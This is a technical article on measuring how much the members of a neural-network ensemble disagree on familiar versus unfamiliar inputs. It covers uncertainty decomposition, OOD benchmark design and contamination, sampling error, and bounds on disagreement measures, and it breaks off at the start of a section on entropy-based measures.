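# Measuring Ensemble Diversity on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Data

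## Why designers want agreement on familiar inputs and disagreement on unfamiliar ones

Ensemble diversity is the extent to which several models for the same task give different predictions for the same input. Researchers care about it because errors that differ between models can cancel when a system averages their predictions, and because disagreement can indicate that an input lies outside what the models learned. The second use depends heavily on which inputs the models disagree on, so researchers measure diversity on two test sets, one of in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same distribution as the training data, and one of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which do not. Unless otherwise noted, OOD inputs here belong to classes absent from the training data.

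The models are neural network classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and output a probability for each class in their training data. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. These probabilities are unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) studies cameras that identify industrial parts, where new parts keep arriving after training has ended. A network has no output for "none of these", and it often gives a new part a high probability of being one of the old ones.

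An ensemble is a set of $M$ models, its members, whose predictions a system combines. The averaged model is the result of taking the mean of the members' class probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

An ensemble predicts the class with the highest average score across its members. In a deep ensemble, the members are networks with the same architecture and training data. They differ because each starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different random order.

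Suppose four ensemble members have been trained to classify images as bolt, nut or washer. The table gives the probabilities they assign to these classes, in that order, for a photograph of a bolt and for one of a spring, which was not in any member's training data.

| | Bolt (known) | Spring (unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 |
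| Member 3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 |
| Member 4 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Averaged model | 0.95, 0.035, 0.015 | 0.45, 0.29, 0.26 |

A user with only member 1 would see "bolt, 90%" for the spring. The averaged model also predicts "bolt", but at 45%, and two of the four members predicted something else. Label disagreement is the fraction of inputs on which a member's predicted class differs from the averaged model's. Thuy and Benoit want it to be as close as possible to 0 on ID data and to 1 on OOD data.

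### Where the training data bind the members

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) note in *Deep Ensembles* that many settings of a network's weights can explain a finite training set equally well. This gives a reason to expect ensemble members to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Training pushes every member towards the same labels on the training examples and on inputs close to them. It does not push members to agree on inputs further away, so differences left over from their random starts can appear there.

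The idea that ensemble members should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which introduced deep ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty. The paper recommended five networks, each trained on the whole dataset. The older practice of training each member on its own random resample gave worse results, probably because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The researchers trained an ensemble on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then tested it on NotMNIST, which has letters in the same format. As they added members, the averaged model's probabilities spread out on the letters but stayed concentrated on the digits. Disagreement was high for letters that looked unlike any digit and low for the letter "I",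 which looks like a 1. None of the letters, including "I", was a training class, so the difference in disagreement reflected how closely each letter resembled the training images.

Fort and colleagues then asked why random starts should be enough. They compared networks from separate training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with variants of one network, such as checkpoints saved along a single run. The variants made similar predictions even when their weights lay far apart, while the predictions of separately trained networks differed much more. The divergence between separate runs grew as the test photographs were corrupted more heavily. On SVHN, a set of house-number images with no CIFAR-10 class in it, that divergence was 0.384, against 0.153 for checkpoints of one run and 0.034 for the least diverse way of perturbing a single solution. The useful disagreement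 therefore came from training the networks independently, not merely from having many of them.

Still, this pattern is observed, not guaranteed. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) treats it as an empirical premise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs. Its disagreement is a useful warning only if the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, which the designer has to check. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a case where the premise fails, with members agreeing even where errors grow.

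### Two reasons to be uncertain

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more training data. If a photograph is so blurred that a bolt and a screw look identical, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more photographs of the same quality will not settle which it is. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares aleatoric uncertainty to several doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to several doctors with firm, contradictory diagnoses.

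The ensemble's average prediction alone cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose four members each assign probabilities to two classes. If every member outputs (0.5, 0.5), the average is (0.5, 0.5). If two members output (1, 0) and two output (0, 1), the average is the same. The entropy of the average, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, is therefore 1 bit in both cases. The members' own entropies are 1 bit each in the first case and 0 in the second. The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average minus the members' mean entropy, which gives 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

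Diversity is a natural proxy for missing knowledge because the ensemble members all fit the training data about equally well. When they disagree on an input, the training data did not determine the answer, and labelled examples of similar inputs probably would. But five networks with one architecture are a narrow sample of the models that fit the data, so they can all agree on a wrong answer.

Other objections concern the entropy difference itself. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that it only estimates the uncertainty that unlimited new data would remove, and can be very inaccurate. Heiss and colleagues add that its size depends on choices such as learning rate and regularisation, which designers usually make without considering diversity, so there is no reason to expect the size to be right. The line between noise and missing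 information also depends on which inputs the model is given. In their example, a model predicts whether a house will sell within a month. Given only price and floor area, much of the outcome looks like noise, but adding the location shows that a good part of that noise was missing information. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention.

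These problems are serious for anyone who uses diversity to quantify ignorance. They matter less when diversity is used only to flag unfamiliar inputs. That requires only that diversity be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which an experimenter can test directly.

### The conflict on familiar inputs

On OOD data, designers can simply aim for disagreement, because no available class is correct and there is no accuracy to protect. On ID data, two aims conflict. Detecting OOD inputs by disagreement calls for less ID diversity, but benefiting from averaging calls for more, since the average of identical members is no better than any one of them. Taken literally, a target of zero ID diversity would favour an ensemble of copies. Fort and colleagues say that members should be accurate, which keeps the bias of the average low, and decorrelated, which lowers its variance.

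An ensemble can have ID diversity close to 0 and still gain accuracy from averaging if its members agree where they are right and differ where they are wrong. For example, if each member is right on 98% of familiar inputs and the members make their errors on different inputs, the averaged model corrects nearly all of the errors. Each member then disagrees with the averaged model on roughly 2% of inputs, which are the ones that member gets wrong. This remaining disagreement marks difficult inputs, where a warning is welcome anyway.

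Thuy and Benoit's results are consistent with this. On familiar parts, a single network reached 97.72% accuracy and a deep ensemble of eight reached 98.53%, with about a third fewer errors. Two classifiers can differ only where at least one is wrong, so if the members were about as accurate as the single network, their labels cannot have differed from the averaged model's on much more than 3.75% of inputs, the sum of the two error rates. The conflict is therefore mild when the members are accurate. It is stronger on harder tasks, where members make many errors and there is more room for both useful and harmful disagreement.

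The harmful sort has an exact description in the simplest case, two classes and a majority vote. Wood and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate a result by Brown and Kuncheva from 2010. In words:

error of the vote = average member error − disagreement where the vote is right + disagreement where the vote is wrong

Disagreement here means the share of all member predictions that differ from the ensemble's vote. It is called "good" diversity when the vote is correct, because the dissenting members' errors were outvoted, and "bad" diversity when the vote is wrong and the dissenting members were right.

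Suppose two ensembles of five members are each tested on ten familiar inputs, so each ensemble makes 50 individual predictions. In ensemble A, two members are wrong on each of five inputs, and all five members are wrong on a sixth. In ensemble B, three members are wrong on each of five inputs. Neither ensemble makes any other errors.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Average member error | 15/50 = 30% | 15/50 = 30% |
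| Disagreement with the vote | 10/50 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |
| of which good | 20% | 0% |
| of which bad | 0% | 20% |
| Error of the vote | 10% | 50% |

A and B have the same ID diversity and the same average member accuracy, yet the vote is wrong on a single input in one and on half the inputs in the other. ID diversity alone cannot distinguish A from B, because label disagreement is calculated without the correct labels. Wood and colleagues prove more generally that the effect of diversity on the error rate necessarily depends on the labels. They also advise against maximising diversity for its own sake, since most changes that increase it also alter the quality of the individual members.

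*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), an audit of language models that answer questions by majority vote, shows how badly raw disagreement can mislead. For groups of three models, pairwise disagreement correlated negatively with the gain from voting on all three question sets (−0.59 to −0.69). Controlling for the best member's accuracy and the members' average accuracy made the correlation weakly positive on two of the sets (0.29 and 0.25) and left it slightly negative on the third. Much of the raw disagreement had come from weak members. Fort and colleagues had addressed the same problem by dividing disagreement by a network's error rate before comparing networks.

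### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The practical use is classification with rejection, in which the system computes an uncertainty score for each input. If the score is below a threshold, the system accepts the predicted label; otherwise it discards the prediction and a human expert labels the input. In a sorting station, disagreement on familiar parts sends the expert work that the classifier could have done, and agreement on an unfamiliar part lets it through with a wrong label. Designers aim for agreement on familiar inputs and disagreement on unfamiliar ones to make both mistakes rare.

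Thuy and Benoit tested this on a mixture of 1,500 images of known parts and 3,000 of unknown ones, so a system that accepted every image could be right at most a third of the time. With a strict threshold, accuracy on the accepted images rose to about 45% for a single network and about 65% for the deep ensemble, though many of the accepted images still showed unknown parts. The ensemble's score was the entropy of its members' averaged prediction, which includes the members' individual uncertainty as well as their disagreement, so the gain can't be attributed to disagreement alone.

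Results like these depend on the threshold. To compare scores more generally, researchers treat the problem as OOD detection, deciding from the score whether an input is ID or OOD, and report two standard figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. A perfect score gives 1 and a coin toss 0.5. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, fixes the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of ID inputs, and gives the share of OOD inputs that it accepts along with them. Lower is better. (Some authors swap the roles of the two sets, which changes the number.)

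Suppose 20 familiar parts and five unfamiliar ones have disagreement scores. Eighteen of the familiar parts score 0.1, one scores 0.4 and one scores 0.7. The unfamiliar parts score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar part, the unfamiliar part has the higher score in 18 + 19 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 96, so AUROC is 0.96. Accepting 95% of the familiar parts means accepting 19, which puts the threshold just above 0.4. One of the five unfamiliar parts, the one at 0.3, is also accepted, so FPR@95 is 20%.

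If the familiar part at 0.4 scores 0.65 instead, AUROC barely moves, to 0.94. But the threshold has to rise above 0.65 to keep 19 familiar parts, so three of the five unfamiliar ones fall below it and FPR@95 jumps to 60%. The average score of the familiar parts rises only from 0.145 to about 0.158. A few familiar inputs with high disagreement can therefore make an alarm miss many unfamiliar inputs, even when average disagreement on familiar inputs is low.

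## Choosing the familiar and unfamiliar test sets

Ensemble members disagree more on some images than on others, so measured diversity depends on the test set as well as the ensemble. An OOD diversity of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing which images were used to measure it.

### Familiar images without a clear label

The ID test set should contain images that come from the same source as the training images but were not used to train any member. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, uses the 50,000 official CIFAR-10 training images for training, 9,000 of the official test images for testing and the other 1,000 for tuning. If a dataset has many near-copies, such as successive frames of one video, a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. A member trained on one frame has in effect learned the answer for the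 next, so measured ID diversity is too low.

Some familiar images are also ambiguous to people. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, about 51 for each. The photographs are only 32 pixels square. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) found in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* that people most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and cars with trucks.

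In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared these votes with the predictions of eight networks. The people were unanimous on 35.7% of the images and the networks on 83.5%. The 35.7% figure exaggerates the ambiguity, because if each of 51 people clicked a wrong label 2% of the time at random, they would be unanimous on only $0.98^{51} \approx 36\%$ of images, even if every image were perfectly clear. A stricter count, in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), found 886 images, about 9%, where the human votes had an entropy of at least 0.25. *CROWDLAB* (2022) points out that CIFAR-10 is fairly easy to label, so other datasets may well be more ambiguous.

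The eight networks disagreed on 21.6% of the contested images, which had also divided people, compared with 7.2% of the others. Contested images made up 64% of the test set but 85% of the images on which the networks disagreed. So some ID diversity comes from the photographs themselves, not from flaws in the ensemble. Removing those photographs would make the ensemble look better than it is, because a deployed system will also encounter images like them. Where human votes exist, it is better to report ID diversity separately for clear and contested images.

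### New conditions or new classes

An unfamiliar image may show a new class or a known object in new conditions, such as a bolt under dimmer light in a sorting station. Images of the second kind are called shifted data.

Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution over image-label pairs as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Read literally, this would include heavily blurred photographs of dogs if the training photographs were all sharp. But in practice the benchmark's split is based on the label, so a blurred photograph of a dog counts as in-distribution because "dog" is still a correct answer.

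The choice of test set also determines whether disagreement is desirable. Suppose two ensembles of five members each classify 100 dimly lit photographs of bolts. In the first ensemble, a single member is wrong on each of five photographs. In the second, two members say "nut" on each of 60 photographs. If each ensemble's averaged prediction matches the majority, both ensembles classify every photograph correctly. Label disagreement is 5/500 = 1% in the first and 120/500 = 24% in the second, but the first is better. Its members are more accurate, and a rule that rejects images on which members disagree would send a person five correctly classified bolts instead of 60. If the photographs showed springs, the second ensemble's behaviour would be preferable, since every available label would be wrong and the rule would reject more of the images.

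Existing detectors handle this distinction badly. Zhang and colleagues took a benchmark based on ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and added shifted images to its ID side. These included images with corruptions such as blur, images of the same objects in other artistic styles, and newly collected ordinary photographs. For most detectors, AUROC against the harder OOD sets fell by more than 10%. For the simplest score, the probability of the top class, it fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, because many shifted images scored as low as images from new classes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown.

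Still, some of those alarms were justified, since the classifier's accuracy was 76.18% on the ordinary ID images and 54.35% once the shifted ones were added. On shifted data, the ensemble's members should agree where the averaged model is right and disagree where it is wrong, which an experimenter can check because the correct labels exist. The growing divergence that Fort and colleagues measured on corrupted photographs is therefore not good in itself. Pooling shifted and new-class images into one "OOD diversity" measure mixes diversity on new-class images, which should be high, with diversity on shifted images, which often should not be.

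### Near and far OOD sets

New classes differ in how closely they resemble the old ones. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD sets as those that differ from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as those that also differ obviously in style. In the current version, the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 contain small photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

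ImageNet-1K is too broad for such a division, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how poorly detectors performed on them. Part of the near–far gap on ImageNet therefore comes from the grouping itself. The table gives their AUROC figures, in percent, for two scores. MSP is the top-class probability mentioned above, and ASH prunes and rescales a network's internal activations before scoring.

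| ID data and score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| ImageNet-1K, MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ImageNet-1K, ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |

On ImageNet, the choice of OOD group matters far more than the choice between ASH and MSP. ASH beats MSP by about two points on near sets, and scores more than 17 points higher on far sets than on near sets.

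The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. OpenOOD treats OOD images as the positives, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged by a system that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, the reverse of the version defined earlier. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports an FPR@95 for ASH of 19.52% on the far sets and 63.33% on the near ones. It attributes the gap to far-OOD images mostly failing to activate the features typical of the class the network predicts, while near-OOD images activate them much as real members of that class do. Adding a score aimed at near-OOD images to ASH raised near AUROC to 81.34% and lowered far AUROC to 95.61%.

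The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty, as the CIFAR-100 row shows. Averages over a group can also hide large differences between its sets. *RankOOD* (2025) lists results for MDSEns, a detector that compares an image's internal features with those of each known class. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its AUROC on three "far" sets is 98.21% for handwritten digits, 53.76% for house numbers and 42.27% for scenes. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a third, "extreme" group and notes that even this can be hard for some detectors. A set can also be too easy to be informative. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on images and text, separates CIFAR-10 from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 100%, but reaches only 91.81% against CIFAR-100.

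None of these scores measures disagreement between ensemble members, so the gap in diversity may not be the same size, though it probably runs in the same direction. In the digit experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, members disagreed little on "I", the letter most like a digit. Testing an ensemble only on far-OOD images is therefore likely to overstate its OOD diversity. A designer should include at least one near set, ideally one that resembles the new objects expected in use, and report each set separately.

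### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

An OOD set is useful only if its images are OOD, and many images in the common sets are not. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from one of its 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K object |
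|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping class lists, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from individual pictures, such as a photograph filed under "sky" that contains an aeroplane. Removing a few bad classes fixes only the first type.

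Out-of-distribution test images that contain ImageNet objects penalise better models. For example, one photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counted its confidence as a failure. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the evaluation counted as a success. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed misses were images containing ImageNet objects.

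The effect on OOD diversity is easy to estimate. Suppose members disagree with the averaged model on 60% of truly unfamiliar images and 2% of familiar ones, and treat the contaminating images like any other familiar image. If 41.6% of the OOD set is contaminated, measured OOD diversity is

$$0.584 \times 0.60 + 0.416 \times 0.02 \approx 0.36$$

With OpenImage-O's 4.9% rate, it would be 0.57. Two papers could therefore report 0.36 and 0.57 for the same ensemble, both calculated correctly.

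SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD, so contamination may explain part of the near–far gap, but not all of it. Bitterwolf and colleagues built the other near set, NINCO, by checking all 5,879 images themselves. The image-and-text detector mentioned above reaches an AUROC of 84.16% on NINCO and 96.74% on Textures, even though Textures is the contaminated set. ImageNet-OOD is a larger hand-curated alternative, with 31,807 images from 637 classes according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

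OOD sets can also be unfairly easy. Zhang and colleagues exclude two once-popular sets of resized photographs because the images contain obvious artefacts, which a detector can pick up regardless of the object shown. For a home-made OOD set, looking through a few hundred random images takes little time and will expose both problems.

### Sampling error and training runs

One member's label disagreement is a proportion $p$ of $n$ test images. If the images are independent draws, its standard error is

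$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 0.004 for a disagreement of 0.02 on 1,500 ID images, and about 0.007 for a disagreement of 0.15 on 3,000 OOD images. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.013 to 0.027 and 0.137 to 0.163. The ID error is smaller in absolute terms but much larger relative to the estimate, which comes from only 30 disagreements. A second member with a disagreement of 0.025 would not be distinguishable from the first on these intervals alone. Halving the error requires four times as many images.

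OOD images are often far from independent. If 3,000 images show only ten kinds of object, 300 of each, ensemble members may agree on nearly every image of one kind and disagree on nearly every image of another. With a correlation of 0.05 between images of the same kind, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 299 \times 0.05 \approx 16$, and the standard error rises from 0.007 to about 0.026. A set of 3,000 images covering 300 kinds would support a claim about new objects in general much better than 3,000 images covering ten.

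The formula also treats the trained networks as fixed. Different random starting weights would produce members that disagree differently on the same images, and a larger test set does not reduce that variation. Measuring it requires training the whole ensemble again. The eight members of one deep ensemble are not eight repetitions, because each is scored against an average that includes all of them. Five repetitions of an eight-member deep ensemble require training 40 networks, calculating both diversities for each ensemble and reporting the spread across the five. Extra runs cannot remove the error from the choice of test images, because all the runs use the same images.

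The variation between training runs depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR model three times, whereas the first OpenOOD used a single run. For MSP on the near-OOD sets of CIFAR-10, AUROC varied by only ±0.25 points. For the same score and sets, *AOE* (2026) reports an FPR@95 of 48.17% ± 3.92, so a three-point improvement in FPR@95 from a single run would mean very little.

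### Keeping the final OOD set out of tuning

Ensemble designers choose many settings, such as the number of members, the learning rate and when to stop training. If they pick the settings with the highest OOD diversity on the final test set, that score will be too high. Suppose 20 combinations of settings all have a true OOD diversity of 0.15, measured with independent errors of 0.0065. The best of the 20 will score about 0.162 on average, by luck alone.

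Worse, the settings come to suit those particular unknown objects, even though the test was meant to show what happens with objects nobody had anticipated. Such gains can be very specific, as with Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a network on sample OOD images. On CIFAR-100, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.27% with plain MSP to 88.30%, but far-OOD AUROC only from 77.76% to 81.41%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD gain to the sample images, which resembled one of the near test sets.

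Their remedy is a separate OOD validation set whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets. For the CIFAR benchmarks, this set contains 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes. Holding out random images from the test classes would not be enough, because tuning could still fit the settings to those classes. Thuy and Benoit avoid the problem by choosing ensemble sizes on ID validation data and using the OOD images only for testing. This is safer when unfamiliar images are scarce, but it gives the designer no direct way to tune for disagreement on them.

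## Measuring each member against the averaged model

With the two test sets chosen, an experimenter still has to turn thousands of predictions into one number for each set. The simplest way is to count labels. For each set, Thuy and Benoit take the averaged model's top class on every image, calculate each member's label disagreement with it, and then average over the members. If $\hat{y}_m(x)$ is member $m$'s top class for image $x$ and $\bar{y}(x)$ is the averaged model's, the member's score and the ensemble's are

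$$d_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_m(x_n) \neq \bar{y}(x_n)\right], \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m$$

$D$ is called the ID diversity when computed on the ID set and the OOD diversity when computed on the OOD set. Two of the four members disagreed with the averaged model on the earlier photograph of the spring, so that photograph adds 0.5 to the total before the total is divided by $N$.

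The members' separate scores are worth keeping, because an OOD diversity of 0.10 could come from eight members that each depart on 10% of images, or from one member that departs on 80% while the other seven never do. In *Diversity Quality (DQ) score*, a guide for their Python package reject, Thuy and Benoit apply this procedure to made-up predictions from ten members on 1,000 inputs. The members' ID scores range from 0.398 to 0.452, with a mean of 0.43, and their OOD scores from 0.625 to 0.676, with a mean of 0.66. The standard error of one ID score is about 0.016 at that sample size, so small gaps between members mean little.

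### Comparing members with one another

Fort and colleagues compared networks directly by measuring the fraction of images on which two networks predict different classes. Pairwise disagreement is the average of this fraction over all pairs of members. For the spring, it is 5/6, or 0.83, because only members 1 and 4 predict the same class, whereas disagreement with the averaged model is 0.5.

The gap arises because the averaged model is a compromise between the members. Two members can differ only if at least one of them departs from the averaged label, so pairwise disagreement is at most twice $D$. It also depends on how often the members that depart from that label disagree with each other. Suppose the averaged model and five of eight members predict "bolt". If the other three all predict "nut", $D$ is 0.375 and pairwise disagreement is 0.54. If the other three each predict a different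 class, $D$ is unchanged but pairwise disagreement rises to 0.64.

Each member also makes up $1/M$ of the average it is scored against, which pulls that average towards its own prediction. In an ensemble of one, $D$ is always zero. A member's share of the average falls from a third in an ensemble of three to an eighth in an ensemble of eight, so larger ensembles can get higher scores even if their members are no more varied. One remedy is to compare each member with the average of the others, though each member then has a slightly different reference.

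The averaged label also depends on how confident the members are. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) discusses temperature scaling, a common correction for over- or underconfident networks. It divides a network's logits (its raw outputs) by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. This never changes a member's top class, but it can change the class with the highest average probability. Suppose three members give class A probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, with the rest on class B. The averaged label is B, with probability 0.58, so two of the three members disagree with it. With $T = 0.25$, the first two probabilities for A become 0.84 and the third nearly 0, and the averaged label becomes A, with probability 0.56. Disagreement with the averaged model falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while pairwise disagreement stays at 2/3 because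 no member has changed its label.

### How high the score can go

On images with a correct label, disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, which gave the ceiling of 3.75% for the industrial parts earlier. There is a floor as well, because two classifiers with different error rates must differ somewhere. If $e_m$ is the member's error rate and $\bar{e}$ the averaged model's, then

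$$|e_m - \bar{e}| \;\le\; d_m \;\le\; e_m + \bar{e}$$

A member and the averaged model disagree most when they are never wrong on the same image. For a member with an error of 2.28% and an averaged model with 1.47%, ID disagreement must be between 0.81% and 3.75%. A published figure outside such a range is a mistake. Because the range is so narrow, low ID diversity largely reflects high accuracy. An ensemble with a 2% error rate will nearly always have lower ID diversity than one with a 20% error rate, even if its designer tried to increase diversity.

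This ceiling is useless on new classes, where every prediction is an error and the two rates add up to 2. A different one applies if the members are fully confident, meaning that each puts probability 1 on a single class. The averaged probability of a class is then the share of members that chose it, so the averaged label is the most popular choice. When $M$ members choose among $K$ classes, at least one class receives $M/K$ votes or more. Votes are whole numbers, so the winner has at least $\lceil M/K \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. That many members agree with the averaged model, and therefore

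$$D \le 1 - \frac{\lceil M/K \rceil}{M}$$

Thuy and Benoit's classifier distinguishes five parts. Most of their ensembles have eight members, but one has three, trained as subnetworks of a single network. The table gives the ceilings for these two sizes and the expected scores if each member predicted one of the five classes with full confidence, independently and at random.

| | 3 members | 8 members |
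|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the averaged model, ceiling | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Disagreement with the averaged model, random choices | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise disagreement, ceiling | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Pairwise disagreement, random choices | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Confident members therefore cannot reach Thuy and Benoit's ideal OOD diversity of 1, and any score built on OOD diversity, such as the DQ score, also has a lower maximum. Eight members with completely unrelated predictions would have an OOD diversity of 0.60, which looks mediocre on a scale from 0 to 1, and three such members would have only 0.48. Pairwise disagreement is 0.80 in both cases, so it is the fairer basis for comparing ensembles of different sizes.

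Members that spread their probability across classes can exceed the ceiling. Suppose there are five classes, A to E, and three members each assign 0.45 to a different top class (A, B or C), 0.40 to D and 0.05 to each remaining class. D averages 0.40, while A, B and C average about 0.18 each. The averaged label is D, which no member predicted, so disagreement is 1. This would count as perfect OOD diversity, even though all three members gave D nearly the same probability as their top class. The ceiling is therefore a guide for confident ensembles. For other ensembles, a score above it shows that many averaged labels were the members' second-ranked classes.

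### Dividing by the error rate

A less accurate network has more opportunity to differ from a reference network because wrong answers can vary at random. ID diversity depends so heavily on accuracy that comparing networks of different quality requires a correction. Fort and colleagues divide diversity by the error rate mentioned earlier, $1 - a$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the network being compared with the reference.

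To judge how much disagreement to expect at a given accuracy, they derive two curves. Let the reference have accuracy $a^*$ on a problem with $C$ classes. The upper curve assumes that the two networks make their errors independently. They then differ in three situations: the reference alone is wrong, the second network alone is wrong, or both are wrong and choose different wrong classes. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the $C - 1$ wrong classes, two of them differ with probability $(C-2)/(C-1)$. Adding up the three situations gives

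$$d_{\text{upper}} = (1-a^*)\,a + a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The lower curve treats the second network as a damaged copy of the reference, in which each label flips to a random other class with probability $p$. Every flip is a disagreement, so $d = p$. Flips lower the accuracy when they hit correct labels, and occasionally raise it when they hit wrong ones, so that $a = a^*(1-p) + (1-a^*)\,p/(C-1)$. Solving for $p$ gives

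$$d_{\text{lower}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

The curves take these values for ten classes and a reference accuracy of 90%, which their best CIFAR-10 networks reached. The figures in brackets are divided by the error rate.

| Accuracy of the second network | Damaged copy | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 (0) | 0.189 (1.89) |
| 85% | 0.056 (0.38) | 0.233 (1.56) |
| 80% | 0.113 (0.56) | 0.278 (1.39) |

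The division does not remove the effect of accuracy, because networks with fully independent errors score 1.89 at 90% accuracy and 1.39 at 80%. So a network's position between the two curves at its own accuracy is more informative than the corrected score alone. Separately trained networks came closer to the upper curve than variants of a single network did but still fell short of it, so their errors overlap more than they would by chance.

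Disagreement can rise above the upper curve or fall below the lower one. Two networks that are each right on 90% of images could make all their errors on different images and disagree on 20%, slightly above the 18.9% expected if their errors were independent. At 64% accuracy, which the smallest of Fort and colleagues' networks reached, they could disagree on 72%, compared with 58% under independence. A copy of a network that changed only correct labels to wrong ones would disagree with the original on a share of images equal to the drop in accuracy, which is less than the lower curve predicts.

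The differences between real variants of one network are also not random. Fort and colleagues obtained a better fit by giving correct and wrong labels different chances of flipping, $p_+$ and $p_-$, linked by $p_- = p_+^{\,e}$. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best exponent was $e = 0.22$. At that value, when 5% of the correct labels have flipped, about 52% of the wrong ones have too. (The appendix swaps the names of this model's formulas for disagreement and accuracy.) Disagreement on familiar images therefore falls mainly on images that the reference already gets wrong, which is roughly what a designer would want from a warning signal.

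On new classes the error rate is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. Comparing a corrected ID score with an OOD score can therefore mislead. A member that disagrees with the averaged model on 2% of ID images and has an error rate of 2.28% gets a corrected score of 0.88. If it disagrees on 15% of OOD images, its OOD score stays at 0.15. Judged by these scores, the member looks far more diverse on familiar images, but it disagrees with the averaged model more than seven times as often on unfamiliar ones. Dividing by the error rate helps to show whether members make different mistakes, but an alarm responds to the uncorrected disagreement rate.

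### Measuring distance between probabilities

A label count treats a member that puts 51% on its top class exactly like one that puts 99% there. Measures that use the full probabilities avoid this, and most of them start from entropy. The entropy of a set of class probabilities $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)\log_2 p(k)$$

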